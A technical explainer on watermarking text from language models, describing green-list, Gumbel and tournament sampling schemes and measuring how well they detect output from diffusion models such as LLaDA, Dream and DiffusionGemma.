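# Watermarking and tracing text written by diffusion language models

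## What is a text watermark, and what does it need from the model that writes?

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that software places in a text while a language model is writing it. Readers do not notice the pattern, but anyone who holds the secret key can test for it to learn something about where the text came from, including which system helped write it. Researchers designed most text watermarks for autoregressive models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) after another from left to right. Diffusion language models instead start from masked or random tokens and refine many positions over repeated steps, in no fixed order. Most watermarks steer each word choice with a number computed from the words just before it, but in a diffusion model those words may not exist yet.

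Watermarking is one of four ways to trace machine-written text. A watermark is in the choice of words, so it remains when someone copies and pastes the text. Signed metadata is a cryptographically signed note that a provider attaches to a file, as in the C2PA standard, which camera makers also use. It is lost when someone copies only the words. Provider logs are stored outputs that a company can search for a match. A post-hoc detector uses style or statistics, without a key, to classify a text as machine-written or not.

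A company that runs its own servers can keep logs of its model's output, which seems to be the simplest option. *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a 2022 talk by Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then working at OpenAI, raises two problems with logs. Answering questions about the log could reveal how other people use the service. A match also proves little if the model would have given anyone the same text, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers. Post-hoc detectors don't need these records, but *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes their performance as inconsistent. They do badly on kinds of text outside their training data and may wrongly flag non-native speakers' writing more often. They also depend on differences between human and machine writing that may shrink as models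 improve.

### How a language model picks a token

At each step an autoregressive model takes in the text so far and outputs one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has 50,000 entries or more. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. Token k, with logit l_k, gets the probability

p_k = exp(l_k) / Σ exp(l_i),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Ordinary software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities (this is sampling), adds it to the text and runs the model again. Raschka, in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, uses the opening "The weather today is cold and", after which the model might give "grey" a probability of 50%, "overcast" 30%, "gloomy" 15% and "cloudy" 5%.

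Operators can make the draw more or less random by changing the temperature, a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. At temperature 1 the probabilities stay as the model produced them. Lower values shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token. Two other common settings, top-k and top-p, discard unlikely tokens before the draw.

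Entropy measures how much choice the model has for the next token. For a set of probabilities it is −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. Two equally likely tokens give one bit, and the four weather words give about 1.65 bits. In a 2023 interview with AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk, Aaronson gave the example of "The ball rolls down the", after which the model gives "hill" a probability of more than 99%, so the entropy is close to zero.

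The watermarks described below all act when a token is drawn from the model's probabilities. They don't change the neural network, so they take little computation to run, but they can influence the choice of token only to the extent that the probability is spread over several options.

### The green-list watermark

The best-known design comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. In the version with a secret key, the software does the following for each new token:

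1. Take the h tokens just before the current position and compute a number from them and the key. This number is the context hash. The same tokens and key always give the same number, but without the key the numbers look random.
2. Use the context hash to start a random number generator, and let the generator split the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
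3. Add a constant δ to the logit of every green token, then apply the softmax.
4. Draw the next token from the changed probabilities.

The basic version uses only one preceding token (h = 1). *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.25 and 0.5 as the usual choices for γ. The green list changes with the context from position to position, so a word that is green in one sentence will often be red in the next.

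Adding δ to a logit multiplies that token's odds against any red token by e^δ. With δ = 2 the factor is about 7.4. If "grey" and "overcast" each have a probability of 50% and only "grey" is green, the probability of "grey" rises to 88%. After "Barack", the model might give "Obama" a probability of 99%. If "Obama" is red, its probability falls only to about 93%, even if every other token is green. The rule therefore has a strong effect only where the model has a choice between likely tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues first considered a stricter rule that bars red tokens altogether, but they point out that the model would then be unable to finish the name "Barack Obama" half the time.

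Detection does not need the model. The detector goes through the text, recomputes the green list at each position from the preceding tokens and the key, and counts how many tokens are green. If the writer knew nothing of the lists, each token had a chance γ of being green, so the count should behave like the number of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin. A binomial test asks how surprising the actual count would be on that assumption. For a text of T tokens, of which G are green, the usual summary is the z-score,

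z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

which is the surplus of green tokens measured in standard deviations.

If the green share is 0.25, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6.1. If the detector counts 90, the surplus is 40 and z is about 6.5. Fewer than one in a billion unmarked texts of that length would reach that count by chance.

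A false positive is an unwatermarked text that the detector flags. The operator controls the false positive rate by choosing the threshold. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z exceeds 4, which should produce about 3 false positives per 100,000 unwatermarked texts. In the example, that means 75 green tokens or more. Many later papers report the detection rate at 1% false positives, which is the share of watermarked texts the detector flags when the threshold is set to flag 1% of unwatermarked texts. In the example, that threshold is about 65 green tokens.

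A 1% false-positive rate is convenient for comparing methods but far too high for screening large collections of text. In *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) work through an example with a rate of 0.1%. Of one million documents, 1,000 are watermarked, and the detector catches 90% of those. It correctly flags about 900 documents and wrongly flags 999, so more than half of the flagged documents carry no watermark.

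The coin-toss comparison is also less accurate for repetitive text. A pair of tokens gets the same colour every time it recurs, so a human text that often repeats a phrase that happens to contain many green tokens can end up with a high green count. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated sequence only once.

In their experiments, with a model of 1.3 billion parameters, texts of about 200 tokens and γ = 0.25, the share of watermarked texts above the threshold of 4 was 72.9% for δ = 1, 99.4% for δ = 2 and 100% for δ = 5. None of the human-written comparison texts in these runs crossed it. A large δ makes the writing worse, since the software pushes the model towards words that fit less well. Researchers usually track this effect with perplexity, which measures how poorly a reference model predicts a text. Low perplexity is a rough sign of fluency, but dull and repetitive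 text has low perplexity too. The watermark raises perplexity most at positions with a moderate amount of choice, because δ changes little where one token is nearly certain, and a green token is as good as a red one where all tokens are equally likely.

The choice of context width h trades secrecy against robustness. With h = 1, someone who collects a lot of output can tabulate which words tend to follow which, and so reconstruct parts of the lists. A wider context makes this much harder but also makes the mark more fragile. If five preceding tokens determine each list, changing one token scrambles the lists at the next five positions. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a width of 2 or 3 for this simple form of hashing.

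### Keyed randomness in place of a bias

The green-list method changes the model's probabilities, whereas Aaronson's 2022 proposal changes only the source of the random numbers that software needs to sample from the model. A pseudorandom function with a secret key supplies these numbers, which look like any other random numbers to a user without the key.

The method has come to be known as the Gumbel rule. For every candidate token v, the software computes a number R_v between 0 and 1 from the key, the preceding tokens and v itself. If the model gives v the probability p_v, the software picks the token with the largest value of

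R_v^(1/p_v).

For example, if two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and keyed numbers 0.6 and 0.9, the first scores 0.6^(1/0.7), about 0.48, and the second scores 0.9^(1/0.3), about 0.70, so the less likely token wins. If its number were 0.75 instead, it would score only about 0.38 and lose. An unlikely token needs a number very close to 1 to win.

This rule picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. Picking the largest R^(1/p) is the same as picking the smallest −ln(R)/p. If R is uniformly random, −ln(R)/p is distributed like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate p. Among several independent events of this kind, the chance that a given one happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The rates here are probabilities and sum to 1, so the rule picks token v with probability p_v. The name comes from an equivalent rule, in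 which the software adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the largest result.

The detector recomputes the number R_t of each token that actually appears in the text and adds up

S = −Σ ln(1 − R_t).

The winning tokens tend to have high numbers, and a number close to 1 adds a lot to the sum. In unmarked text, R_t is uniform between 0 and 1 (*Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes*, 2026), so each term averages exactly 1. An unmarked text of 200 tokens should score around 200, with a standard deviation of about 14. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the score of unmarked text follows a gamma distribution, so an operator can calculate the threshold for any desired false-positive rate instead of estimating it from samples.

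How far watermarked text rises above that level depends on entropy, or how uncertain the model's next token is. When one token has all the probability, it is chosen whatever its number is, and the term still averages 1. When two tokens are equally likely, the one with the higher number is chosen, and the average term rises to 1.5. Two hundred such choices would give an expected score of 300, against 200 for unmarked text, a gap of seven standard deviations. Real text mixes both kinds of position. Aaronson reported in his lecture that a prototype at OpenAI needed a few hundred tokens for a reasonable signal. OpenAI never deployed it. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson attributes this partly to the company's worry that customers would dislike watermarking and move to a competitor.

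A watermark is distortion-free if, averaged over all possible keys, the software outputs each token with exactly the probability that the model gave it. Under any one key, the choices are still skewed, and the detector measures that skew. The green-list watermark is not distortion-free. Papers have used the term in several senses. Dathathri and colleagues distinguish a weak form, which holds for each single token, from stronger forms that hold for a whole response or for several responses together. The plain Gumbel rule meets only the weak form. If the same few tokens appear twice in one response, the keyed numbers repeat too, and the text can fall into a loop. The usual fix is to switch the watermark off whenever a context repeats.

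The Gumbel rule also leaves no randomness once the key and the prompt are fixed, so a user who asks for a second version of an answer gets the same text again. To vary the output, Sander and colleagues switch at random between two keys, which weakens detection somewhat.

### Tournament sampling in SynthID-Text

In 2024, Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a different sampling method, SynthID-Text, in *Nature*. Google uses it in its Gemini chatbot, and Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version for Claude models.

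SynthID-Text computes a seed from the key and the last four tokens. It uses the seed to derive several functions that each score every token in the vocabulary 0 or 1. It then draws candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed, and runs a knockout tournament between them. Each round uses the next function. In each pair, the token with the higher score advances, and ties are broken at random.

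Raschka's weather example shows a tournament with eight candidates and three rounds, each scored by a different function. In round order, "grey" scores 1, 0, 1, "overcast" 0, 1, 0, "gloomy" 0, 0, 1 and "cloudy" 1, 0, 0. Likely words enter more than once, so "grey" has four of the eight places. In the first round, "grey" beats "overcast" in one pair. The other three pairs tie, and "cloudy", "overcast" and another "grey" go through. In the second round, "grey" ties with "cloudy" and advances by luck, while "overcast" beats the other "grey". In the final, "grey" beats "overcast" 1 to 0, so the winner has two 1s out of a possible three.

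The detector recomputes these scores for every token in a text and averages them. The average should be near one half for unmarked text and somewhat higher for watermarked text. Dathathri and colleagues use 30 rounds, which would require drawing a billion candidates if done literally, so they use an equivalent calculation instead. Each round adds evidence but uses up some of the available entropy, so later rounds contribute less.

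With two competitors in each match, the method is distortion-free at the level of single tokens. The candidates are drawn at random, so two answers to the same prompt can differ. To check quality in use, Dathathri and colleagues compared about 20 million Gemini responses with and without the watermark. The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. This is strong evidence that chatbot users do not notice the mark, but the comparison did not test rare tasks in which a small shift in wording might matter.

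Published comparisons disagree on detection strength. Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text detected more watermarked texts than the Gumbel rule at equal length, mostly where entropy was low. Sander and colleagues, whose own method builds on the Gumbel rule, cite a later large-scale comparison in which that rule performed better. Both groups have a stake in the outcome, and the result also depends on the models, sampling settings and scoring formulas used.

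### One green list for every position

Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023) simplified the green-list watermark in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* by removing its dependence on context. The key splits the vocabulary once, and the same green list applies at every position in every text. They call this fixed green list Unigram. As before, the software adds δ to the green logits, and the detector counts green tokens and computes the z-score.

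A fixed green list makes the watermark more robust to editing. When the list depends on the previous token, replacing a word can spoil two positions, its own and the next one. With a fixed list, it can spoil only its own, and Zhao and colleagues prove that their version withstands twice as many edits. Even shuffling the sentences doesn't change the count of green tokens. In their example from a model with 13 billion parameters, a watermarked answer had a z-score of 11.1. Its perplexity was 12.47, compared with 12.19 for an unmarked answer to the same question.

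That unmarked answer had a z-score of −2.4, which is rather far from zero for a text with no watermark. A single example proves nothing, but a fixed list does make such swings more likely, because a text about one subject repeats the same words and they keep the same colour throughout. This is why the error guarantees proved by Zhao and colleagues improve with the diversity of a text as well as its length. The larger drawback is that the list is hard to keep secret. Anyone who studies enough output can work out which words it favours, and can then forge text that the provider's model did not write but its detector accepts.

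### Why code and exact facts carry little signal

All these methods need the model to have more than one acceptable continuation. If there is only one, a bias towards green tokens either changes nothing or makes the text wrong, and a keyed random number has no effect on the choice. Anthropic's explanation gives the example "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", where the next word has to be "Mathematica". Computer code contains many such positions, though comments allow more choice. Proofreading also allows very little choice, since nearly all of the words come from the original writer.

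In experiments by Kirchenbauer and colleagues with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the detector caught 98.4% of about 500 watermarked texts. All the misses were among the quarter of texts with the lowest entropy. One was a near-copy of an existing news story, with a z-score of −1.1. Another was a hockey report full of dates and times in a fixed format, with a z-score of 2.4.

Longer texts can make up for low entropy. Aaronson told AXRP that the number of tokens needed grows with 1 divided by the square of the average entropy, so halving the entropy quadruples the length required. Lowering the acceptable error rate, α, requires much less additional text, because the length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α.

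The limit is likely to tighten as models get better. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer possible next tokens, and that training on human feedback can narrow the range further. Anthropic also warns that text from its Sonnet 4.6 model may not reliably carry the watermark when a developer changes the sampling settings (temperature, top-p or top-k) from their defaults.

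Some newer methods aim to make better use of the little choice available. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025) presents two distortion-free watermarks built for low-entropy predictions. Sander and colleagues focus on the detector, using a small auxiliary model to estimate the entropy at each position and giving more weight to positions where the writing model had a choice. Neither approach can create a signal where the probabilities leave no choice.

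### What the generator and the detector must share

Dathathri and colleagues divide a watermark into three parts. A seed generator produces a keyed number for each position, a sampling method uses that number to pick a token, and a scoring function later measures how well the tokens and numbers agree. The score is meaningful only if the detector computes the same numbers that the sampling method used. If any input to the seed generator's hash is wrong, the hash gives an unrelated number, and the token at that position agrees with it only by chance.

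Lecture notes from MIT (2026) define the detector as a function of the key and the text alone, because anyone who comes across a suspicious text lacks access to the prompt and the model. Without the prompt, the detector cannot recover the model's probabilities. Aaronson explained to AXRP that it can still recompute the keyed numbers, provided that the generator made them from something visible in the finished text. It also needs the generator's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, because a different cut would change every hash.

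For most schemes, that visible input is the preceding tokens. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) treats the number of preceding tokens as a basic parameter of any green-list watermark. SynthID-Text uses four. Aaronson's prototype used sequences of five tokens, made up of four preceding tokens and the candidate. The fixed green list is an exception because it needs only the key. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) also avoids depending on the preceding tokens. It keeps a version of the Gumbel rule but replaces the hash with a stored sequence of random numbers that the generator and detector share. The detector must then align the text with that sequence.

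Using the preceding tokens also requires them to be fixed before the generator picks the current one. An autoregressive model always meets this condition. When it picks the twentieth token of an answer, the sixteenth to the nineteenth are already fixed, so the generator computes its number from the same tokens that the detector will later use. Gloaguen and colleagues observe that diffusion language models often break this condition. Such a model may settle the twentieth token while the nineteenth is still masked, so the generator has no complete context to hash.

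## How do diffusion models write text, and who uses them?

Diffusion models are best known for generating images. They start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture remains. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* points out that text needs a different kind of noise, because tokens are separate items and not values on a scale. A pixel can be slightly too bright, but there is no word that is "cat" with a little noise added. Many diffusion language models therefore replace tokens with a mask, a placeholder for an unknown token, and learn to predict the missing tokens.

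### Filling in a masked answer

In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 2.3 trillion tokens. For each training text, they picked a random masking rate between 0 and 1, masked each token with that probability, and had the model predict the masked tokens from the remaining ones. The model learned to fill in any pattern of masked tokens, including a fully masked text. It can use the tokens on both sides of a masked token, whereas an autoregressive model can use only those to the left of the token it is predicting.

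To answer a prompt, the software does the following:

1. Place a row of masked positions after the prompt. The operator decides in advance how many positions there are and how many passes the model may take to fill them.
2. Run the network once. This pass gives every masked position its own set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary.
3. Draw a token for each masked position from its probabilities.
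4. Keep the tokens in which the model has the most confidence, and mask the others again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no masks remain.

Confidence here usually means the probability the model gave to the token. If the answer is shorter than the row, the model fills the spare positions with an end-of-text marker, which the software removes.

A simple rule sets how many tokens go back behind the mask. If a share t of the answer is masked before a pass and the share afterwards should be s, the software masks s/t of the new predictions again. Suppose that a user asks "Why is the road shut?" and that the software allows seven tokens and four passes. The masked share should fall from 1 to 3/4, 1/2, 1/4 and 0. After the first pass the software masks three quarters of the seven predictions again, or about five. After the second it masks two thirds of those five, about three, and after the third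 it masks half of those three, leaving one. The answer might develop like this, with □ for a masked position:

| Pass | Answer after the pass | Tokens fixed in the pass |
|---|---|---|
| Start | □ □ □ □ □ □ □ | none |
| 1 | □ □ □ the road □ □ | "the", "road" |
| 2 | □ snow □ the road □ night | "snow", "night" |
| 3 | □ snow blocked the road last night | "blocked", "last" |
| 4 | Heavy snow blocked the road last night | "Heavy" |

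In the first pass, the question makes "the road" a safe guess for the middle of the answer, but the end is less certain because "last night" and "this morning" would both fit. The model might give "last" a 50% probability and "this" 45% at the sixth position, and "night" 50% and "morning" 45% at the seventh. The software draws the two tokens independently, so *Watermarking Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) expresses the probability of the whole set of draws as the product of the probabilities at each position. In the example, there is a 45% chance of drawing "last morning" or "this night". Remasking uncertain tokens reduces this problem, because once "night" is in place, the next pass can take it into account and "last" becomes very likely.

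The software therefore fixed "night", "snow" and "the" each before the word to its left. It drew "road" in the same pass as "the", so neither draw could depend on the other. Only "blocked" and "last" each had a left neighbour in place from an earlier pass. The software filled in the first word, "Heavy", at the end. The finished sentence contains no trace of this unmasking order, and a different order could have produced the same seven words.

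The number of passes sets a trade-off between speed and quality. With seven passes, the model could choose one token at a time, basing each choice on the tokens already chosen. A single pass would be fastest, but the model would choose all seven tokens at once, without basing any choice on the others.

In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) used the same masked process but started from the weights of Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it further on 580 billion tokens, about a quarter of the number used to train LLaDA. The resulting model, Dream, does especially well on tasks where later parts of the answer constrain earlier ones. It scored 81.0 on Sudoku puzzles, against 21.0 for Qwen2.5. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored slightly lower than Qwen2.5, at 69.5 against 71.9.

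### Random order, confidence and blocks

Nie and colleagues explain that, in principle, the software should randomly choose which tokens to mask again, because training also masks tokens at random. Early masked diffusion models did this, according to *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026). If such a model fixes one token at a time, then at most positions the left neighbour will already be fixed half the time when the model chooses the current token. The four preceding tokens that SynthID-Text uses will all be fixed only one time in five, because the current token has to come last among the five.

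LLaDA's developers found that keeping the tokens the model is most confident about gives better answers, and *MDPO* (2025), a paper on training these models, also reports a significant advantage over random masking. The order in which tokens are kept then depends on the prompt, the model and the earlier draws. In the example, "the road" came first because it was already in the question.

In both of these methods, a token that survives one round of masking is never masked again. *MDPO* proposes a variant that records the highest confidence each position has reached so far and can mask a token again even if an earlier pass kept it. A word can therefore serve as context for its neighbours and still be missing from the final text.

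Many systems also work partly from left to right. They divide the answer into blocks and finish each block before starting the next, but they can fill in the tokens within a block in any order. Nie and colleagues offer this as an option for LLaDA. In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) made it the default for two open models with 16 billion and 100 billion parameters. Working in blocks lets the software store and reuse its calculations for finished blocks, and removes the need to fix the answer's length in advance.

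Bie and colleagues treat an autoregressive model as a block diffusion model with a block size of 1. They converted existing autoregressive models by raising the block size in stages to 4,096 tokens, where the whole training sequence was one block. They then reduced the block size to a small number, such as 32, for everyday use. Block size affects how much context a watermark can rely on. The first token of a block always has its complete left context because the previous block is finished, but a token in the middle of the block may not. With smaller blocks, more tokens are close to the end of a finished block.

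### Starting from random tokens

Another family of models starts with random tokens instead of masks. The main example is DiffusionGemma, which Google released in June 2026. The model works on a block of 256 tokens, which Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) calls a canvas. Each position on the canvas starts with a token picked at random from a vocabulary of 262,000.

On each pass, the network computes probabilities for all 256 positions, and the software draws a token for each. Starting with the most certain (lowest-entropy) position, the software accepts draws in order until their combined entropy reaches a small limit. It fills all other positions with new random tokens. The next pass processes the whole canvas again, so the software can replace a previously accepted token if the surrounding text now makes it unlikely. Once the canvas is finished, its tokens are permanent,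 and the model moves on to the next 256.

The software stops when the average entropy is very low and two passes in a row give the same most likely token at every position. This takes about 12 passes on average and at most 48. Code tends to need fewer passes than ordinary prose.

The position to a token's left is always filled, but during most of this process it may hold a random token or one that the software will later replace. A watermark's context hash computed from that token would then differ from the one the detector computes. The recommended sampler also ends by taking the most likely token at each position instead of making a final random draw, so a watermark that acts only on the random draws can affect the final text only by changing the canvas that the last pass takes in.

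### Continuous diffusion and infilling

Some earlier systems, known as continuous diffusion models, stayed closer to image diffusion. They represent each token as a vector, a list of numbers, add noise to the numbers and train a network to remove it. They then have to turn the vectors back into tokens, which some designs, such as Diffusion-LM, do by rounding each vector to a token. According to the DiffusionGemma team, the main weakness of this approach is that valid tokens occupy a tiny part of the space, so the process can drift to places that correspond to no token, and rounding then produces incoherent text. The amount of computation required has been another obstacle. Nie and colleagues cite an estimate that a continuous model with 1 billion parameters needs 64 times the computation of an autoregressive model to perform as well. Designs that round vectors at the end also produce no token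 probabilities during generation, so a green list or the Gumbel rule has nothing to act on. Other continuous designs, such as CDCD, do predict token probabilities.

Masked diffusion models can fill a gap in an existing text, a task called infilling, without special training. The software keeps the user's words on both sides unchanged and masks only the gap. Autoregressive models need training on rearranged text to do this. On a test of filling in missing code, LLaDA scored 73.8, about the same as the autoregressive LLaMA 3 8B at 73.3. In an infilled document, the user's words carry no watermark, and they may make up most of the text a detector receives.

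### Why faster autoregressive models still write left to right

Models that are not diffusion models can also produce several tokens per pass, by using speculative decoding. A small model drafts a short continuation, typically 8 tokens, and the large model checks the whole draft in one pass. The software keeps the drafted tokens before the first one that fails, so a token can enter the text only if every token to its left has already passed. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, good versions of this method yield 3 to 6 tokens per pass.

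Multi-token prediction works on the same principle, except that extra components of the model draft the next few tokens instead of a separate model. Some drafting methods propose all their tokens in parallel, but the large model still checks each one based on the tokens before it. The model still produces the final text from left to right, so a context hash works as usual.

### Speed and adoption

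Speed is the main commercial attraction of diffusion models. An autoregressive model serving one user spends most of its time loading weights from memory, and it has to reload them for every token. A diffusion model uses each load to process many positions at once. The DiffusionGemma team measured that a pass over 256 positions takes 3.2 times as long as an autoregressive pass that yields one token, and each pass adds about 20 tokens to the finished text on average.

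DiffusionGemma has 25.2 billion parameters and uses 3.8 billion of them for each token. Google built it by retraining Gemma 4, an autoregressive model of the same size. On one Nvidia H100 server chip, DiffusionGemma writes 1,479 tokens per second on average, while Gemma 4 writes 204, or 303 with multi-token prediction. The advantage shrinks when one chip serves many people at once, because an autoregressive model can then use the weights for all of their requests each time it loads them. At around 32 simultaneous requests, Gemma 4 starts to produce more text in total.

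The conversion also made the model less capable. On problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, DiffusionGemma scored 69.1 and Gemma 4 scored 88.3. DiffusionGemma can still write autoregressively, and in that mode it scored 84.2, though it wrote only 204 tokens per second. Google DeepMind suggests a service could choose the mode for each request according to its difficulty and urgency. The same model could then produce text in either mode, and a detector would have to handle both.

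Google published DiffusionGemma's weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can run the model with their own sampling software. It can run on a desktop computer instead of in a data centre. Deutscher (2026), in *Google open-sources speedy DiffusionGemma text diffusion model*, reports more than 700 tokens per second on the GeForce RTX 5090, a desktop graphics card, and Google's *DiffusionGemma the developer guide* states that a compressed version fits into 18 GB of graphics memory. Within weeks of the release, developers had adapted the model for speech recognition in several languages and for drafting radiology reports. Google's earlier Gemini Diffusion, from 2025, was available only through the company's own interface.

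The most visible commercial supplier is Inception, a company in California whose Mercury models also run behind an interface. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5*, published in September 2026, gives a speed of 1,107 tokens per second. It counts thousands of developers and dozens of large companies among the users of the previous version, Mercury 2, and reports that usage grew more than tenfold after that version's launch. Customers use the models in three main areas:

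- **Search.** A single query can require dozens of model calls to plan the search, rewrite the query, rank the results and summarise sources.
- **Voice.** OpenCall, which makes telephone agents, brought the typical response time of its model down to about 170 milliseconds.
- **Coding.** Augment Code uses Mercury to shorten the records of long programming sessions. The switch cut the time for this from about 150 seconds to 27 and the cost by 90%.

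Much of this text goes to another program or to a synthetic voice that reads it aloud, so people never see it in writing. These early uses are quite different from the essays and news articles most people have in mind when they discuss watermarks.

Mercury 3 followed on 19 October 2026. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that the model is more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury model and generates 1,068 tokens per second. It can take in a million tokens at once, up from 260,000. Early customers use it for customer support, tutoring and web browsing, so more of its output goes directly to people. Neither announcement explains the order in which Mercury fixes its tokens or whether it can revise them, so outsiders can't easily judge which watermarks would suit it.

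The leading general-purpose models are still autoregressive. *Inception's Mercury 3* (Constantin, 2026) describes most language models as autoregressive, and the DiffusionGemma team writes that such models dominate the field. Inception calls Mercury 3 the most capable diffusion language model released so far, but compares it with GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic built for speed and low cost. *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics* (Hiner, 2026) also places it level with the two companies' low- and mid-tier models. So far, customers have adopted diffusion models for tasks where a fast answer matters more than the best possible one.

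## Do existing watermarks work on diffusion models without changes?

Some watermarks work on diffusion models without changes. A fixed green list, which favours the same tokens at every position, makes nearly all of a model's text detectable, though it lowers the quality of the writing. Watermarks that depend on the preceding tokens lose much of their signal, because diffusion models often choose a token before the ones preceding it have been filled in. Many diffusion samplers also start with the tokens the model is most confident about, and a watermark has little influence on those.

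### How much signal a green list loses

The simplest way to adapt a context-hashed green list is to use it only when every token in the context is already in place. The software then adds δ to the green tokens as usual. If any context token is still masked, it draws the new token without a watermark. The finished text doesn't show which tokens were watermarked, so the detector counts green tokens at every position.

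Suppose the model fills one position at a time in random order, and the context is the k tokens just before the current one. The context is complete only if the current position is filled after all k of them. Each of these k + 1 positions is equally likely to be filled last, so the context is complete with probability 1/(k + 1).

Take a text of 200 tokens and a green share of 0.25. Suppose that 60% of the tokens are green where the watermark applies and 25% elsewhere. The expected results are:

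| Context | Positions with a complete context | Expected green tokens | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always complete | 200 | 120 | 11.4 |
| k = 1 | 100 | 85 | 5.7 |
| k = 2 | 67 | 73 | 3.8 |
| k = 4 | 40 | 64 | 2.3 |

At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector needs about 65 green tokens to flag a text, so with k = 4 it would miss roughly half of the watermarked texts. The z-score is inversely proportional to k + 1 but grows only with the square root of the length, so getting back to a z-score of 11.4 would take 800 tokens with k = 1 and 5,000 with k = 4.

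Real systems depart from these assumptions. If the model fills many positions per pass, neighbours filled in the same pass can't serve as context for each other. With four equal passes in random order, the left neighbour is available only 37.5% of the time instead of 50%. The green rate is also unlikely to be 60% everywhere, because the model tends to fill positions with a complete context late, when the surrounding words leave it less choice.

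With a confidence-based order, by contrast, LLaDA tends to work from left to right. *DMark* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found that the left neighbour was already in place 67% of the time when LLaDA chose a token. *TANGO* (Arabi, Weinberger and colleagues, 2026) found about 61% for the token two places to the left. A random order would give 50% in both cases. LLaDA probably leans this way because the prompt is on the left and the model is most confident about the words closest to it.

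### Measured detection rates

Three groups have tested this simple adaptation on large diffusion models. Gloaguen and colleagues used 600 prompts, a temperature of 0.5 and a random decoding order, with LLaDA working in blocks of 25 tokens. The answers averaged 275 tokens on LLaDA and 213 on Dream. Wu and colleagues used texts of 200 tokens, a temperature of 0 and a confidence-based order. Arabi and colleagues used texts of 128 tokens and a temperature of 1. All detection rates below are at a 1% false positive rate.

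| Test | Context | δ | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | one token before | 4 | 63% | 49% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | two tokens before | 5 | 83% | 70% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | one token on each side | 5 | 69% | 74% |
| Wu and colleagues | one token before | 2 | 49.6–71.2% | 54.4–59.5% |
| Arabi and colleagues | preceding tokens | 2 | 17% | not tested |

Wu and colleagues' ranges cover two kinds of prompt and, for LLaDA, two versions of the model. Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 99.4% of watermarked texts of about 200 tokens from an autoregressive model, using δ = 2 and a much stricter threshold.

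In the table, a context of two tokens gave higher detection rates than a context of one. This does not fit the derivation, since the wider context should be complete less often. However, Gloaguen and colleagues also raised δ from 4 to 5 for the wider contexts, so their figures do not isolate the effect of width.

Missing context cannot be the whole explanation either. If 67% of positions have their left neighbour, the z-score in the worked example is still 7.7, and the detector should catch almost every text. Wu and colleagues caught far fewer, so their watermark must also have been weak at the positions where it applied. With their green share of 0.5, a text of 200 tokens that just reaches the 1% threshold has roughly 116 green tokens, 16 more than expected by chance. If those 16 all come from the 134 positions with a context, about 62% of the tokens there are green. With δ = 2 and a free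 choice among many equally good tokens, the figure would be 88%. At most positions, one token was evidently so much more probable than the others that a bias of 2 did not change the choice.

Detection rates also drop quickly at stricter thresholds. For one version of LLaDA, Wu and colleagues detected 71.2% of the text continuations at a 1% false positive rate but only 30.4% at 0.5%. The second figure is imprecise because they had 500 texts per setting, so the stricter threshold depends on two or three unmarked texts.

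The weak watermark also made the models less accurate. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the simple adaptation with one token of context cut Dream's average accuracy on six standard tests from 50.4% to 35.8%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Dream's accuracy fell from 38.1% to 13.5%. LLaDA's average fell much less, from 59.4% to 55.5%. These tests ran at a temperature of 0.1, which leaves the model so little choice that a bias strong enough to change a token tends to replace a right one with a wrong one.

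### Filling from left to right or in blocks

If missing context causes much of the loss, generating text in a fixed left-to-right order should restore the signal. Gloaguen and colleagues forced LLaDA to use this order, which turns the simple adaptation into the original green-list watermark. Detection improved greatly at the same perplexity and nearly matched that of the scheme they designed for diffusion models.

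This would make generation slower and less flexible for an operator. Operators are more likely to choose an order that starts with low-entropy positions. In the same experiments, that order gave unmarked text a perplexity about 40% lower than a random order did. With the low-entropy order, the simple adaptation still performed much worse than the purpose-built scheme.

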